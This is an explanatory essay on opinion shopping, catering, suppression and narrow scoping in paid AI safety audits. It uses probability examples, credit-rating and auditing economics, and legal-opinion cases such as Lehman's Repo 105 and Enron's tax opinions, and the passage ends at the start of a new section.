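# Paid sign-off and opinion shopping in AI safety assurance

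## What is a paid sign-off, and what counts as opinion shopping?

A paid sign-off is a signed professional judgement that one party buys so that someone else will act on it. Companies buy sign-offs from lawyers, accountants, rating agencies and testing laboratories. AI developers now commission them too, from outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or review a developer's safety work. Usually the party being assessed chooses the professional and pays the fee, an arrangement called the client-pays model. Opinion shopping is an abuse of this model in which a client approaches several professionals, or threatens to replace its current one, to get a favourable conclusion.

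One of the oldest kinds of sign-off is the opinion letter, a signed letter in which a lawyer states a legal conclusion that the client or another named party may rely on. In the nineteenth century, underwriters of railroad bonds hired lawyers to write these opinions and printed them on the bonds for purchasers. "Attestation" is a broader term for a signed statement by an outside party that a claim, system or practice meets a stated standard. "Assessor" here means anyone who gives either document, whether a lawyer, auditor, rating agency or AI evaluator.

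Some assessors are gatekeepers, meaning they can block a transaction or product by refusing to approve it. Outsiders trust a gatekeeper's signature because the gatekeeper stands to lose more from a bad one than it earns in fees. CNA's *To Avoid or Embrace*, an insurer's guide to legal opinions, treats the lawyer's reputation, practice and livelihood as a kind of collateral. Many AI assessors have no power to block a release. A developer that commissions a voluntary test can release the model whatever the test finds.

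### Who chooses, who pays, who reads and who loses

A client buys the sign-off and an assessor signs it. A relying party (an investor, a customer, an official, a member of the public) acts on it without being able to check it. A regulator has power over the client, the assessor or both.

A bank may refuse to lend to a company until the company's lawyer delivers a letter stating, for instance, that the company legally exists and has the power to take on the loan. Practitioners call this letter a closing opinion. The Working Group on Legal Opinions Foundation's *Statement of Opinion Practices* (2017) defines it as an opinion that counsel for one party gives to the other party at the closing of a deal, to satisfy a condition of the other party's obligation to close. The company selects the lawyer and normally pays. Unless the letter provides otherwise, only the recipient it identifies, here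 the bank, may rely on it, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Reliance Parties to Third-Party Opinion Letters in Commercial Real Estate Finance Transactions* (2021).

If the letter is wrong, the bank may be unable to enforce the loan. The bank was never the lawyer's client, so it would not normally sue for malpractice. Willis (2025) explains in *Managing Professional Liability Risks in Preparing Legal Opinions* that recipients usually claim negligent misrepresentation, meaning roughly that the lawyer carelessly told them something false and they relied on it. The regulator here is the authority that licenses and disciplines lawyers. Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 2.3* allows a lawyer to write an evaluation for outsiders only if the lawyer reasonably believes that doing so is compatible with the rest of the client relationship.

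Illinois is the first American state to order outside audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires any developer that builds the largest models and has revenue above $500 million to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer selects the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

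Customers, investors and the public are the relying parties, and they read the version that the developer has edited. They also bear most of the loss. The act targets events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, but it caps a developer's penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty. Injured people cannot sue under the act, though it does not affect their remedies under other laws.

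The bank is in a much better position because it asked for the letter, has lawyers who can object to the wording, and can refuse to lend.

### Four ways a sign-off goes wrong

Opinion shopping happens before anyone signs. For example, a developer might ask three laboratories how they would decide whether its model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, then hire the one whose threshold the model will not reach. Talking to several assessors counts as shopping only if the purpose is to get a favourable opinion. A developer may instead want a lower price, a biologist for a question about pathogens, or a second opinion on a finding it honestly thinks is mistaken, and if it publishes both opinions, it misleads nobody. Outsiders can rarely see the purpose, since a shopper's contract looks like any other. Threatening to change assessor also counts as shopping, even if the client never carries out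 the threat.

Catering happens when an assessor bends its own standard to win or keep a client. Suppose an evaluator has always treated one successful bypass of a model's safeguards as a failure, but decides a month before its contract comes up for renewal that two or three are tolerable. This need not be deliberate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that bias towards a paying client can be unconscious. They also say that assessors face an implicit pressure to avoid awkward findings, because their access to future models depends on staying on good terms with the developer.

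Suppression keeps an unfavourable finding from relying parties, either by contract or by ending the engagement before a report exists. For example, an assessor might tell a developer by telephone that its safeguard against bioweapon questions fails in Portuguese, and the developer might pay the invoice and close the project that week. Developers and assessors mostly work under private contracts whose terms outsiders never see. As Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely reveals whether someone has softened or withheld a bad result.

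Narrow scoping limits the question or the assumptions so that a true answer looks more reassuring than it is. For example, a developer might have its chatbot tested with web access switched off, then cite the good result to customers buying an agent that browses, downloads files and runs code. Lawmakers can produce the same effect across a whole industry. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. The legal profession has a partial remedy. Florida's *Rule 4-2.3* requires a lawyer who reports an evaluation to outsiders to indicate any material limits on the scope of the inquiry or on the disclosure of information.

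A ban on false reports would cover few of these practices. It might cover catering, if someone could prove what standard the assessor used before. It would not cover a report that nobody signed, an honest report from the third laboratory the client asked, or a correct answer to a narrow question.

### Why anyone buys one

One reason to pay for a sign-off is to inform prospective customers, such as hospitals or government agencies, by showing them an assessment they could not carry out themselves. If those customers can tell a strict assessor from a lax one, the developer does better with the strict one. Relying parties sometimes have other uses for the document. According to *Third-party Legal Opinions*, a frequently stated purpose of a closing opinion is to stop the lawyer who signed it from later attacking the validity of the deal.

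Clients also buy sign-offs to satisfy a rule. The bank will not lend without its letter, and Illinois will fine a developer that skips the audit. These clients have good reason to buy the cheapest document that qualifies. Lawmakers can respond by controlling who may issue these documents, as California did with two laws in September 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or models. The other bars unregistered persons from conducting certain AI audits from 2029.

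The remaining reason, and the most important for what follows, is protection from penalties. Around 2000, buyers of tax shelters, which are deals designed mainly to reduce tax, received opinion letters they could later use to argue that they had relied on professional advice and owed no penalty, even if they owed the tax. A legislature can make such protection explicit through a safe harbour, which legally protects a party that meets a stated condition, such as holding an attestation. Without a safe harbour, a court may still treat the attestation as evidence of care.

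AI audits already have this appeal. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's note on the Illinois act, lists as the first advantage of an audit that it helps a company demonstrate compliance and so lowers the risk of regulatory inquiries. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits for the sake of safety, likewise expect them to help companies that adopt AI show in advance that they took reasonable care. The Illinois act has no safe harbour for a clean audit, but it exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances from its ban on misleading claims about risk. A favourable report would be the obvious evidence that a statement qualifies.

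The motive is dangerous because it creates demand for favourable conclusions. A client that buys a sign-off to inform customers needs them to keep believing the assessor from year to year, while a client that buys one for legal protection needs a favourable conclusion from somebody respectable enough to satisfy a judge. That protection is worth most when the conclusion turns out to be wrong, because that is when someone seeks a penalty. An unfavourable report can be worse for the client than no report. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege (the right to keep certain communications with lawyers confidential) in the audit process. This advice is ordinary and prudent, and it shows how early clients start thinking about who will read the result.

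### What an AI safety assessment covers

An assessment may cover a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. It may cover safeguards, such as the training and filters meant to stop that help from reaching a user, and whether they withstand a determined attacker. Or it may cover the developer's compliance with its own safety framework, the document that sets out which capability levels the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The Illinois audit mostly covers compliance.

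Assessors also do different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessors who rerun a developer's tests, review the design of those tests, check the reasoning that leads from results to a release decision, attack the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. An evaluator that measures a model's hacking skill generates a fact. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence that Anthropic had supplied, and outside readers could not see some of the facts behind its conclusion.

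These conclusions rest on judgement much more than a bookkeeping check does, where any two competent clerks comparing a cash ledger with a bank statement will find the same discrepancy. A full financial audit also needs plenty of judgement. Competent biologists may well disagree about whether a high score on questions about pathogens means that a model could help build a weapon or only that it knows general microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum gives this question as an example of what a reviewer must decide, and concedes that reviews of safety reasoning vary with the reviewer's expertise. The raw measurements vary too, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously hard to build,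 and there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise.

Keller and Weise (2019), in *Obtaining National Consensus on Key Opinion Practices*, describe a multi-year project in which two professional bodies set down the practices that American lawyers commonly accept for closing opinions. AI assessors have no equivalent set of accepted practices, which leaves more room for honest disagreement and so gives clients more opinions to shop among.

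### The case for letting the client pay

The developer holds the model, the training records, the incident reports and the staff who can explain them, so any assessment that goes beyond the public product needs its cooperation. The developer also gains from the result, through sales, insurance and early warning of faults, so it seems fair that it should pay. Public money is scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and several million dollars a year at the two highest, which are not yet feasible. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year; its American counterpart has far less, and most governments struggle to recruit and keep such experts. Developers' money fills part of the gap, even in investigations. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding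 who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of model time, run on credits that OpenAI paid for.

This is a good argument for making developers pay, but a much weaker one for letting them choose the assessor. Many assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. A legislature can require the developer to pay and still limit its influence over the assessor. It can require the assessor or the person in charge to change after a fixed number of years, or provide for back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of an assessment to test whether the first assessor reported truthfully.

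## Can shopping mislead even when every assessor is honest?

The public can get an inflated picture of a system's safety even when every assessor applies its own standard faithfully and reports exactly what it found, because the developer decides which report the public sees. This happens whenever competent assessors sometimes disagree and refusals to sign off stay private.

### The arithmetic of showing only the first pass

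Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 of every 100 AI systems submitted for assessment are safe and 30 are unsafe. An honest but fallible assessor passes a safe system 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If each system is assessed once, 63 safe systems and 6 unsafe ones pass. Since 63 of the 69 systems that pass are safe, a pass raises the probability that a system is safe from 70% to about 91%.

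Now suppose each developer can try up to five assessors, stops at the first pass and publishes only that. Assume for the moment that the assessors' errors are independent. The probability that all five refuse an unsafe system is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about 20 of the 30 unsafe systems get a pass. Practically all 70 safe systems pass too, since the chance of five wrong refusals is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. About 20 of the 90 systems with a pass are therefore unsafe, which raises the unsafe share from 9% to 22% even though no assessor has lowered its standard.

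The estimate changes greatly if readers learn that four assessors refused before the fifth agreed. A safe system produces that sequence with probability 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009, and an unsafe one with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082. Weighting these by the 70% of systems that are safe and the 30% that are unsafe gives 0.000063 and 0.0246. The probability that the system is safe is therefore 0.000063 / (0.000063 + 0.0246), or about 0.3%. The four refusals outweigh the approval because an unsafe system is eight times as likely as a safe one to be refused by each assessor (80% against 10%), while a safe system is only 4.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to be approved (90% against 20%).

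| Assessors the developer may try | Unsafe systems that get a pass | Chance that a system is safe, if readers see only the pass | Chance that it is safe, if readers know that all but the last refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 87% | 57% |
| 3 | 49% | 83% | 14% |
| 4 | 59% | 80% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% | 0.3% |

The 78% averages two groups. Of the 90 passes, 69 came at the first attempt, and 91% of those systems are safe. The other 21 came after at least one refusal, and only about a third of those systems are safe. A reader who sees only the pass cannot tell which group a system belongs to, so a developer that asked one assessor and passed gets less credit than it deserves.

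The calculation applies only if the system stays the same throughout. If a developer fixes the system after a refusal and then passes, the refusal applied to an earlier version, and the assessment worked as intended. Outsiders who see only the final pass cannot tell this case from one where the developer took an unchanged system to another assessor.

### When assessors make the same mistakes

Real assessors read the same papers and often run the same public tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that half the time all five share a method and reach the same verdict, and the other half they judge independently. An unsafe system then gets a pass with probability 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 67%, or about 44%. A safe system gets one about 95% of the time, so a system with a published pass has an 84% chance of being safe. If the assessors always agreed, the developer would gain nothing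 by asking a second one. An unsafe system's chance of a pass would return to 20%, and the chance that a system with a published pass is safe would return to 91%.

If every assessor uses a test that misses the same flaw, a developer has little to gain by shopping around, but an honest second opinion will miss the flaw too. Assessors who use different methods catch more flaws between them, but they are also more likely to disagree, which gives a developer a reason to shop among them.

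The 0.3% figure is less robust than the 78%. Suppose that one safe system in ten has a feature that most assessors distrust, so it passes only 18% of the time, while the other safe systems pass 98% of the time. The average for safe systems is still 90%. But four refusals followed by a pass now leave a 19% chance that the system is safe, because the sequence may have come from a safe system with the distrusted feature. That is still a very poor result for a system somebody wants to sell, but it is over 70 times the earlier figure. If a whole school of assessors rejects a design on principle, four refusals from them may provide little more evidence than one.

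### More complicated products, more to gain

Economists worked out much of this theory for credit ratings, where the company issuing a bond pays an agency to grade it. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without an obvious collapse in standards, so Skreta and Veldkamp, in research published in 2009, looked for something else that could have set off the ratings inflation before the financial crisis, and settled on the complexity of the assets. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased forecast, and issuers choose which forecasts to publish. The forecasts nearly coincide for a simple asset but spread out for a complicated one, so the most favorable forecast of a complicated asset lies further from the truth.

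If scores follow a bell curve centered on the true score, the best of five independent scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations too high. For a model whose true score is 60 out of 100, the best of five averages about 62 if the standard deviation is 2 points and about 72 if it is 10 points.

This prediction is discouraging for AI assessments because methods are unsettled, and a new kind of product, such as an agent that can spend money, is likely to arrive before assessors agree on how to test it. The gain from shopping would then be largest for the newest systems, which outsiders know least about. Kronlund's *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found a similar pattern in corporate bonds, with the strongest effects among those hardest to rate.

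Skreta and Veldkamp's result depends on buyers who take a published rating at face value. Ideally, experienced buyers would learn to discount it.

### Why sceptical readers are not enough

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, assume that investors are fully rational and rating agencies are honest. In their model, an issuer has a project that may be good or bad, and at the start it knows no more than the investors do. It can buy a rating from one agency, look at it, decide whether to buy a second from another agency, and then publish whichever ratings it likes.

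If investors can see which agencies an issuer has hired, the issuer gains nothing by hiding a rating. Investors assume that any hidden rating is low, since the issuer would have published a high one, so the issuer may as well publish them all. Economists call this unraveling. It does not happen when investors cannot see which agencies were hired, because the issuer may have hidden a low second rating or never asked for one. Investors who always assumed the worst would underpay the many issuers that had nothing to hide, so they settle on a price in between. At that price, an issuer with one high and one low rating can hide the low one and sell a project that is not worth its cost.

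Like a reader who gives a shopped pass 78% credence, the investors are right on average. But they are still wrong about particular projects, so some bad ones get built. Sangiorgi and Spatt compare this to an exam that students can retake in private, reporting only their best score. Universities can learn to discount the scores, but students still take too many exams, the examining body collects the fees, and universities admit some of the wrong students.

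In the model, the market also may not fix this problem on its own. Issuers as a group are worse off when they can shop in secret, but no single issuer can prove that it didn't shop. When Sangiorgi and Spatt let each agency decide whether to announce its engagements, agencies did not stay open about them, because they could charge more for a rating that the client could keep secret. Selective disclosure occurs only if ratings contain some error and a second rating is cheap enough.

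The number of ratings bought is hard to verify, partly because the parties can decide what counts as a rating and what was only a preliminary view. An AI developer could likewise describe an early test with awkward results as a pilot or a scoping exercise. Full assessments are expensive and require staff time and access to the model, which should discourage developers from repeating them. But a developer may learn most of what it needs to know from a few conversations about thresholds, which take almost no time or money.

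Two of the model's assumptions make it too optimistic for AI. One is that the issuer starts out ignorant. A developer has its own test results and may know which assessor's method will miss a particular weakness. If the developer in the worked example could predict every verdict, it would go straight to an assessor that would pass its system, provided one of the five would. The same 67% of unsafe systems would get through, but with no refusals on record, which limits what any rule on disclosing contacts with assessors can achieve.

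The other assumption is that relying parties can protect themselves by paying less. Investors in the model break even because the price falls to reflect possible concealment. But someone harmed in a cyberattack that an AI system made possible may never have bought the system or seen its attestation, so a lower price would not protect them.

### When assessors start to bend

In the models so far, shopping misleads even without misconduct by assessors. Catering, where assessors relax their standards to please clients, lets more unsafe systems pass. In the worked example, an assessor that relaxes its standard until it passes 40% of unsafe systems would approve 12 of the 30, even if no one shopped around.

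*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), an influential account of when auditors give in, defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the reasoning of a companion paper. An auditor learns about a client during the first audit, which makes later audits cheaper. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid below cost in the first year and expect to recover the loss from later fees. A client that threatens to leave has leverage because the auditor would lose those later profits.

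The same profits can also keep the auditor honest, because an auditor that gives in to one client risks losing the others if the lapse comes out. In a simple model, all clients are equally valuable, refusing one means losing it for certain, and giving in comes to light with probability *q*, in which case every client leaves. With *N* clients, refusing keeps *N* − 1 of them, while giving in keeps (1 − *q*) × *N* on average. Giving in is therefore more profitable whenever *N* is less than 1/*q*. If the chance of exposure is 10%, an auditor with fewer than ten clients gains by giving in, and at 5% the threshold is twenty.

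Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an assessor that specialises in them could hardly reach either number. For a non-profit evaluator that takes no fees, future access to models can have the same effect as future profits do for an auditor. A large accounting or testing firm has far more to lose across its other business, so DeAngelo's argument favours it. But Simunic and Stein point out that the link between the size of the bond and the probability of discovering a breach is vague, and that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, which the argument depends on. A large firm may have a strong incentive to report a dangerous capability but not know how to find it.

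*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models catering and shopping together. A rating agency sees an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good, then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it chooses to publish that rating. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, while others trust the rating, perhaps because their pay hardly depends on how the investment performs or because a rule requires them to buy highly rated products. An official who needs a certificate on file before buying an AI system is in much the same position as these trusting investors.

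The agency inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. That damage is the probability that an investment with a bad signal is actually bad, times the probability that a bad investment defaults, times the value of the agency's future business. If these are 80%, 10% and $10 million, the expected damage is $800,000, so the agency would inflate its rating for a fee of $1 million. Issuers can afford higher fees when investors are more trusting. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more rating inflation in booms, when trust is high and failures are rare, and for clients that bring repeated or large business.

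The model's most awkward result for anyone designing a market in AI assurance is that, over a broad range of conditions, two rating agencies serve investors and issuers worse than one. Two ratings could carry more information, but the issuer can pick the more favorable one. By this reasoning, licensing more independent verification organizations and letting developers choose among them could make attestations less reliable. The model leaves out reasons for wanting several assessors, such as a shortage of capacity or the risk that a single assessor has a blind spot.

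Bolton and colleagues also assume that after a default investors can tell whether the agency lied. They call this assumption somewhat extreme even for bonds, and it is much harder to accept for AI. A model may be able to help someone build a weapon even if no user ever asks it to. If harm does occur, the assessor can say, perhaps truthfully, that its test was reasonable at the time. If the chance of a visible failure is 1% instead of 10%, the expected damage in the example falls to $80,000, and a much smaller fee is enough to tempt the assessor.

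### Can reputation keep assessors in line?

Many economists would answer that approval from an assessor known to approve everything is worthless, so assessors have strong reason to protect their reputations. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, makes this case for auditing. A company in trouble wants a compliant auditor that outsiders believe to be strict. The auditor's healthy clients want it to actually be strict, because a scandal casts doubt on their accounts too. After a scandal they will either leave or demand lower fees, so the auditor loses income even if no court punishes it. Arruñada adds that people in the market can act on evidence that would not stand up in court, and that most of those weighing it are professionals with good reason to be well informed.

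This is a serious argument, and it holds under conditions that one can check. For Arruñada, the key condition is that the assessor's fee income is spread over many clients. The assessor must also expect to profit from its reputation in future, which is difficult if newcomers can undercut its fees until no profit is left. Its lapses must be discovered reasonably often. Finally, enough clients must want to convince careful customers, because clients that buy sign-off only for legal protection or to satisfy a rule will not leave a lax assessor.

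AI assurance currently meets these conditions poorly, because there are few leading developers and many failures would be hard to detect or to trace to a bad assessment. Large customers and insurers could help by comparing assessors' past conclusions with what later happened. Even then, the discipline might be intermittent. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency reports accurately until investors trust it, then exploits that trust by inflating ratings. The temptation to do so is stronger when complex products bring in more of the agency's business.

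Assessors' reputations also do nothing to stop a developer from shopping among honest assessors. The fifth assessor in the worked example followed its usual method and made the kind of error it makes one time in five. It may not know that four others refused, and its good reputation makes the pass more useful to the developer. The developer's own reputation could restrain shopping if its approved models kept failing in public more often than people would expect from a 91% pass. With a few major releases a year, that record would take a long time to build.

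Assessors can build credibility by publishing findings that nobody commissioned. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) model rating agencies that issue unfavourable ratings without a request from the issuer, which shows investors that the agencies can resist the temptation to inflate. Unsolicited ratings are lower than solicited ones in this model, but they are not unfairly low, because issuers pay to publish all the favourable ones. Under certain conditions, the practice makes rating standards stricter overall. An AI evaluator can build a record this way on released products, which anyone with an account can test, but not on unreleased models or internal safeguards, because the developer controls access to them.

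## How can a sound legal opinion still mislead, and when do opinion letters work?

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, relied for years on an accounting practice that depended on a lawyer's letter. Nobody has shown the letter's answer to be wrong, but it still helped Lehman keep about $50 billion of borrowing off its published balance sheet at the peak. This is the clearest example of narrow scoping, where an opinion correctly answers a question that is too narrow.

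### Why Lehman wanted a "true sale"

Investment banks borrow much of their cash through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to repay the cash with interest and take the securities back a short time later. Accountants ordinarily treat a repo as a loan, so the bank keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the repayment it owes as a debt.

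Lehman called its own variant Repo 105 because it handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. A version for shares required $108. The bankruptcy examiner found that these deals were otherwise nearly identical to ordinary repos, but Lehman booked them as sales (Valukas, 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*). It took the securities off its balance sheet, used the cash to pay other debts, and borrowed again a few days into the new quarter to buy the securities back.

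A bank with $1,000 of assets and $50 of its own capital has a leverage ratio (assets divided by capital) of 20. If it raises $100 through an ordinary repo and uses the cash to pay off other debt, it has swapped one debt for another, and the ratio is still 20. If it books the same repo as a sale, its assets fall to $900 and the ratio falls to 18, even though it must still repay the $100 next week.

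From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce leverage, and Lehman used the device more. The amounts below include its use of the version for shares.

| Quarter end | Removed from the balance sheet | Part that came from Lehman's US entities | Reported leverage | Leverage without the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | $8.3 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
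| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | $14.9 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | $13.6 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, wrote in its working papers that anything that moved the ratio by 0.1 was usually material. Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9. A Repo 105 transaction cost more than an ordinary repo with the same securities, so it made little sense as a way to raise cash. Ten days before the end of the May quarter, one employee wrote, "Anything that moves is getting 105'd." Lehman told investors none of this, and stated in the notes to its accounts that it treated repos as borrowing.

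American accounting rules allowed a bank to book a repo as a sale only if the securities were out of reach of the bank and its creditors, even in bankruptcy. That is mainly a legal question, so auditors usually wanted a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was a "true sale". Lehman could not find an American law firm that would give one, and its accounting manual said that lawyers could not provide such an opinion under US law. Lehman went to Linklaters, a London firm, which issued an opinion under English law in 2001 and updated it in 2004 and 2006.

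### What the English letter covered

The 2006 version, Linklaters' *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement*, is a nine-page letter to Lehman's London entity. It deals only with whether English law treats a bank's transfer of securities under a standard repo contract as a sale or as a charge. A charge secures a debt while the borrower keeps a property right in the asset.

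Linklaters reasoned from the terms of the contract. The buyer must eventually return equivalent securities, but in the meantime it can sell the ones it received or mix them with its own assets. The seller therefore keeps no property right in the securities it handed over, only a contractual claim to equivalent ones, so the transfer is a sale.

Anyone who reads the letter can see its limits. Linklaters examined only the standard contract. Its opinion covered only English law and assumed that no foreign law would affect the answer. It also assumed that the contract was valid, that the seller owned the securities, that the parties had no side agreement, and that the securities were easy to buy and sell. Ease of trading mattered because if the seller could not replace the securities in the market, a court might order their return, and the seller would then have a property right after all. Linklaters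 added that whether ownership had passed depended on the law of the place where the securities were.

These are normal limits, and Lehman seems to have respected the one about tradable securities most of the time. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* cites a report that there was no suggestion Linklaters had broken UK law. Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 met the American accounting standard. He concluded that a court could find Lehman's accounts materially misleading either way, because Lehman had not disclosed what it was doing.

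Investors wanted to know how much Lehman owed, but the letter only settled who owned some bonds for about a week. The transfer could be a true sale under English law even though Lehman had to raise $50 billion within days to buy the bonds back.

### How American bonds reached an English opinion

Lehman's American entities could not use the letter directly, since it was addressed to the London entity and concerned contracts under English law. So they passed bonds to London through an internal repo, and the London entity passed them on to an outside counterparty under the English contract. When the deal ended, the bonds came back the same way. Because Lehman published one set of accounts for the whole group, the reduction appeared in its American filings.

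American entities supplied between about a fifth and a third of the total at each quarter end, so most of the securities were not sent from America to London. But the whole programme depended on the English opinion. Lehman's former global financial controller knew that the firm could not get an American opinion and that American entities were sending assets to London for these deals. He told Valukas that this had not concerned him because "I never linked the issues in my head."

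Lehman's opinion shopping was unusual because it chose a more convenient legal system rather than a more compliant lawyer. The American lawyers who would have refused and the English lawyers who agreed may all have been right about their own law. As in the models of honest assessors, outsiders suffered because they saw the effect of the favorable opinion but never learned that other lawyers would have refused to give one.

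Only the London entity could rely on the letter, and Lehman could not quote it in public documents without consent, though Lehman could give a copy to its auditors for preparing the balance sheet. Those terms protected Linklaters but not investors. Lehman could publish the smaller number that the letter made possible without quoting the letter, so investors never saw its carefully stated assumptions.

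### When the client supplies the doubtful fact

Most of Linklaters' assumptions were probably true. But with Enron, the energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001, the lawyers assumed the point that was in doubt.

From 1995 Enron carried out a dozen large deals designed to turn expected tax savings into reported profit. Several aimed to deduct the same loss twice. According to the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (2003), Enron agreed to pay advisers and promoters about $88 million for the deals, projected that they would produce roughly $2 billion of accounting income, and had reported $651 million of it by 2001. Vere-Jones reported in *Firms sweat it out as Joint Committee slams Enronitis* that Enron required its lawyers to state that a deal "should" comply with the law, a wording that expresses high confidence but not certainty.

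American tax authorities and courts can disregard a deal that has no real purpose beyond its tax benefits, so many of the opinions turned on whether Enron had a genuine business purpose. Enron told its lawyers that it did, and the committee's staff found that the lawyers did not bother to look further. In one case advisers had helped to create the purpose. Enron's presentation on the Project Steele deal was titled "Show Me the Money!". The staff called the law firm Akin Gump's $1 million opinion on that deal "disturbing", and criticised Shearman & Sterling's $1.1 million opinion on Project Apache for "unquestioning reliance" on what the company said.

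An opinion built this way has the form "if the client had a business purpose, the deal should work". That may be good law, but a reader learns almost nothing from it, because anyone who doubts the deal doubts that the client had a business purpose. The managing partner of Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main law firm, argued in testimony about a different set of Enron deals that lawyers who give opinions do not approve the client's business judgement and are not responsible for its accounting. This defence is reasonable when the question is whether a company may build a pipeline, but much less convincing when the legal result depends on why the client did the deal.

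The staff did not determine whether any adviser had broken the tax rules. But Senator Baucus, who had helped to request the inquiry, said in *Hearing Statement of Senator Max Baucus* (2003) that many of the letters might be worthless.

### Letters that release penny stocks

A company can issue shares privately without the disclosures that a public offering requires, but the holders cannot freely resell them. Before lifting this restriction, the transfer agent, which keeps the company's register of shareholders, usually asks for a lawyer's letter stating that an exemption applies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these sales, brought a case against a Florida lawyer over fraudulent letters that had released more than 70 million shares for trading (SEC, 2012).

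Here someone other than the client does ask for the letter and can reject it, yet the letters have often been very poor. *SEC charges Calif. lawyer with fraud* (Ostrowski, 2013) described a lawyer who advertised letters at $285 each, or $195 with a volume discount, and promised that penny stocks were not a problem. Another lawyer often wrote at least three a day, according to SEC allegations summarised in the California Lawyers Association's *SEC Charges Nevada Lawyer With Issuing False Legal Opinions*.

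OTC Markets, which runs the largest American electronic system for trading shares outside the main exchanges, responds to bad letters by publishing a list of lawyers whose letters it will not accept. Securities Lawyer 101, a law-firm blog, advises companies to check the list before hiring a lawyer. Transfer agents and brokers often refuse letters from the same lawyers, so a lawyer on the list can lose much of their practice. In 2021, OTC Markets also added a field for prohibited service providers to the compliance data it supplies to customers (OTC Markets, 2023).

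The case of Diane Dalmy, a Denver lawyer, shows how the list works and how a lawyer can get round it. OTC Markets warned her in June 2009 about deficient letters for fifteen companies, as an SEC judge later recounted, and put her on the list three months later. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), she then recruited a largely retired divorce lawyer to sign letters that she wrote. Between 2014 and 2016 he signed at least 85 letters, for more than 25 companies, and checked none of the letters. Several from March 2014 relied on an exemption in section 3(a)(10) of the Securities Act. A month later he wrote to her, "I simply do not understand what 3a10 is." OTC Markets did not list him until March 2017, and the SEC (2019) later obtained judgments against both.

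Transfer agents sometimes miss even simpler warnings. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that a California lawyer wrote 17 such letters after the state bar suspended him and at least 73 more after it disbarred him, and that these letters helped move billions of shares.

The list is still useful because it lets every reader learn from one reader's bad experience. But it names only lawyers, so if a careful lawyer declines to write a letter for a particular block of shares, the transfer agent can't learn this from the list, and the shareholder can ask another lawyer. Transfer agents also have limited reason to investigate. If the letter is false, most of the losses fall on people who buy the shares later, and the transfer agent has a signed letter on file.

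### Why closing opinions cause so little trouble

The client also picks and pays the lawyer who writes a closing opinion, the letter a bank requires before it lends. Yet these letters lead to few scandals or lawsuits, so the client-pays model cannot fully explain the failures elsewhere.

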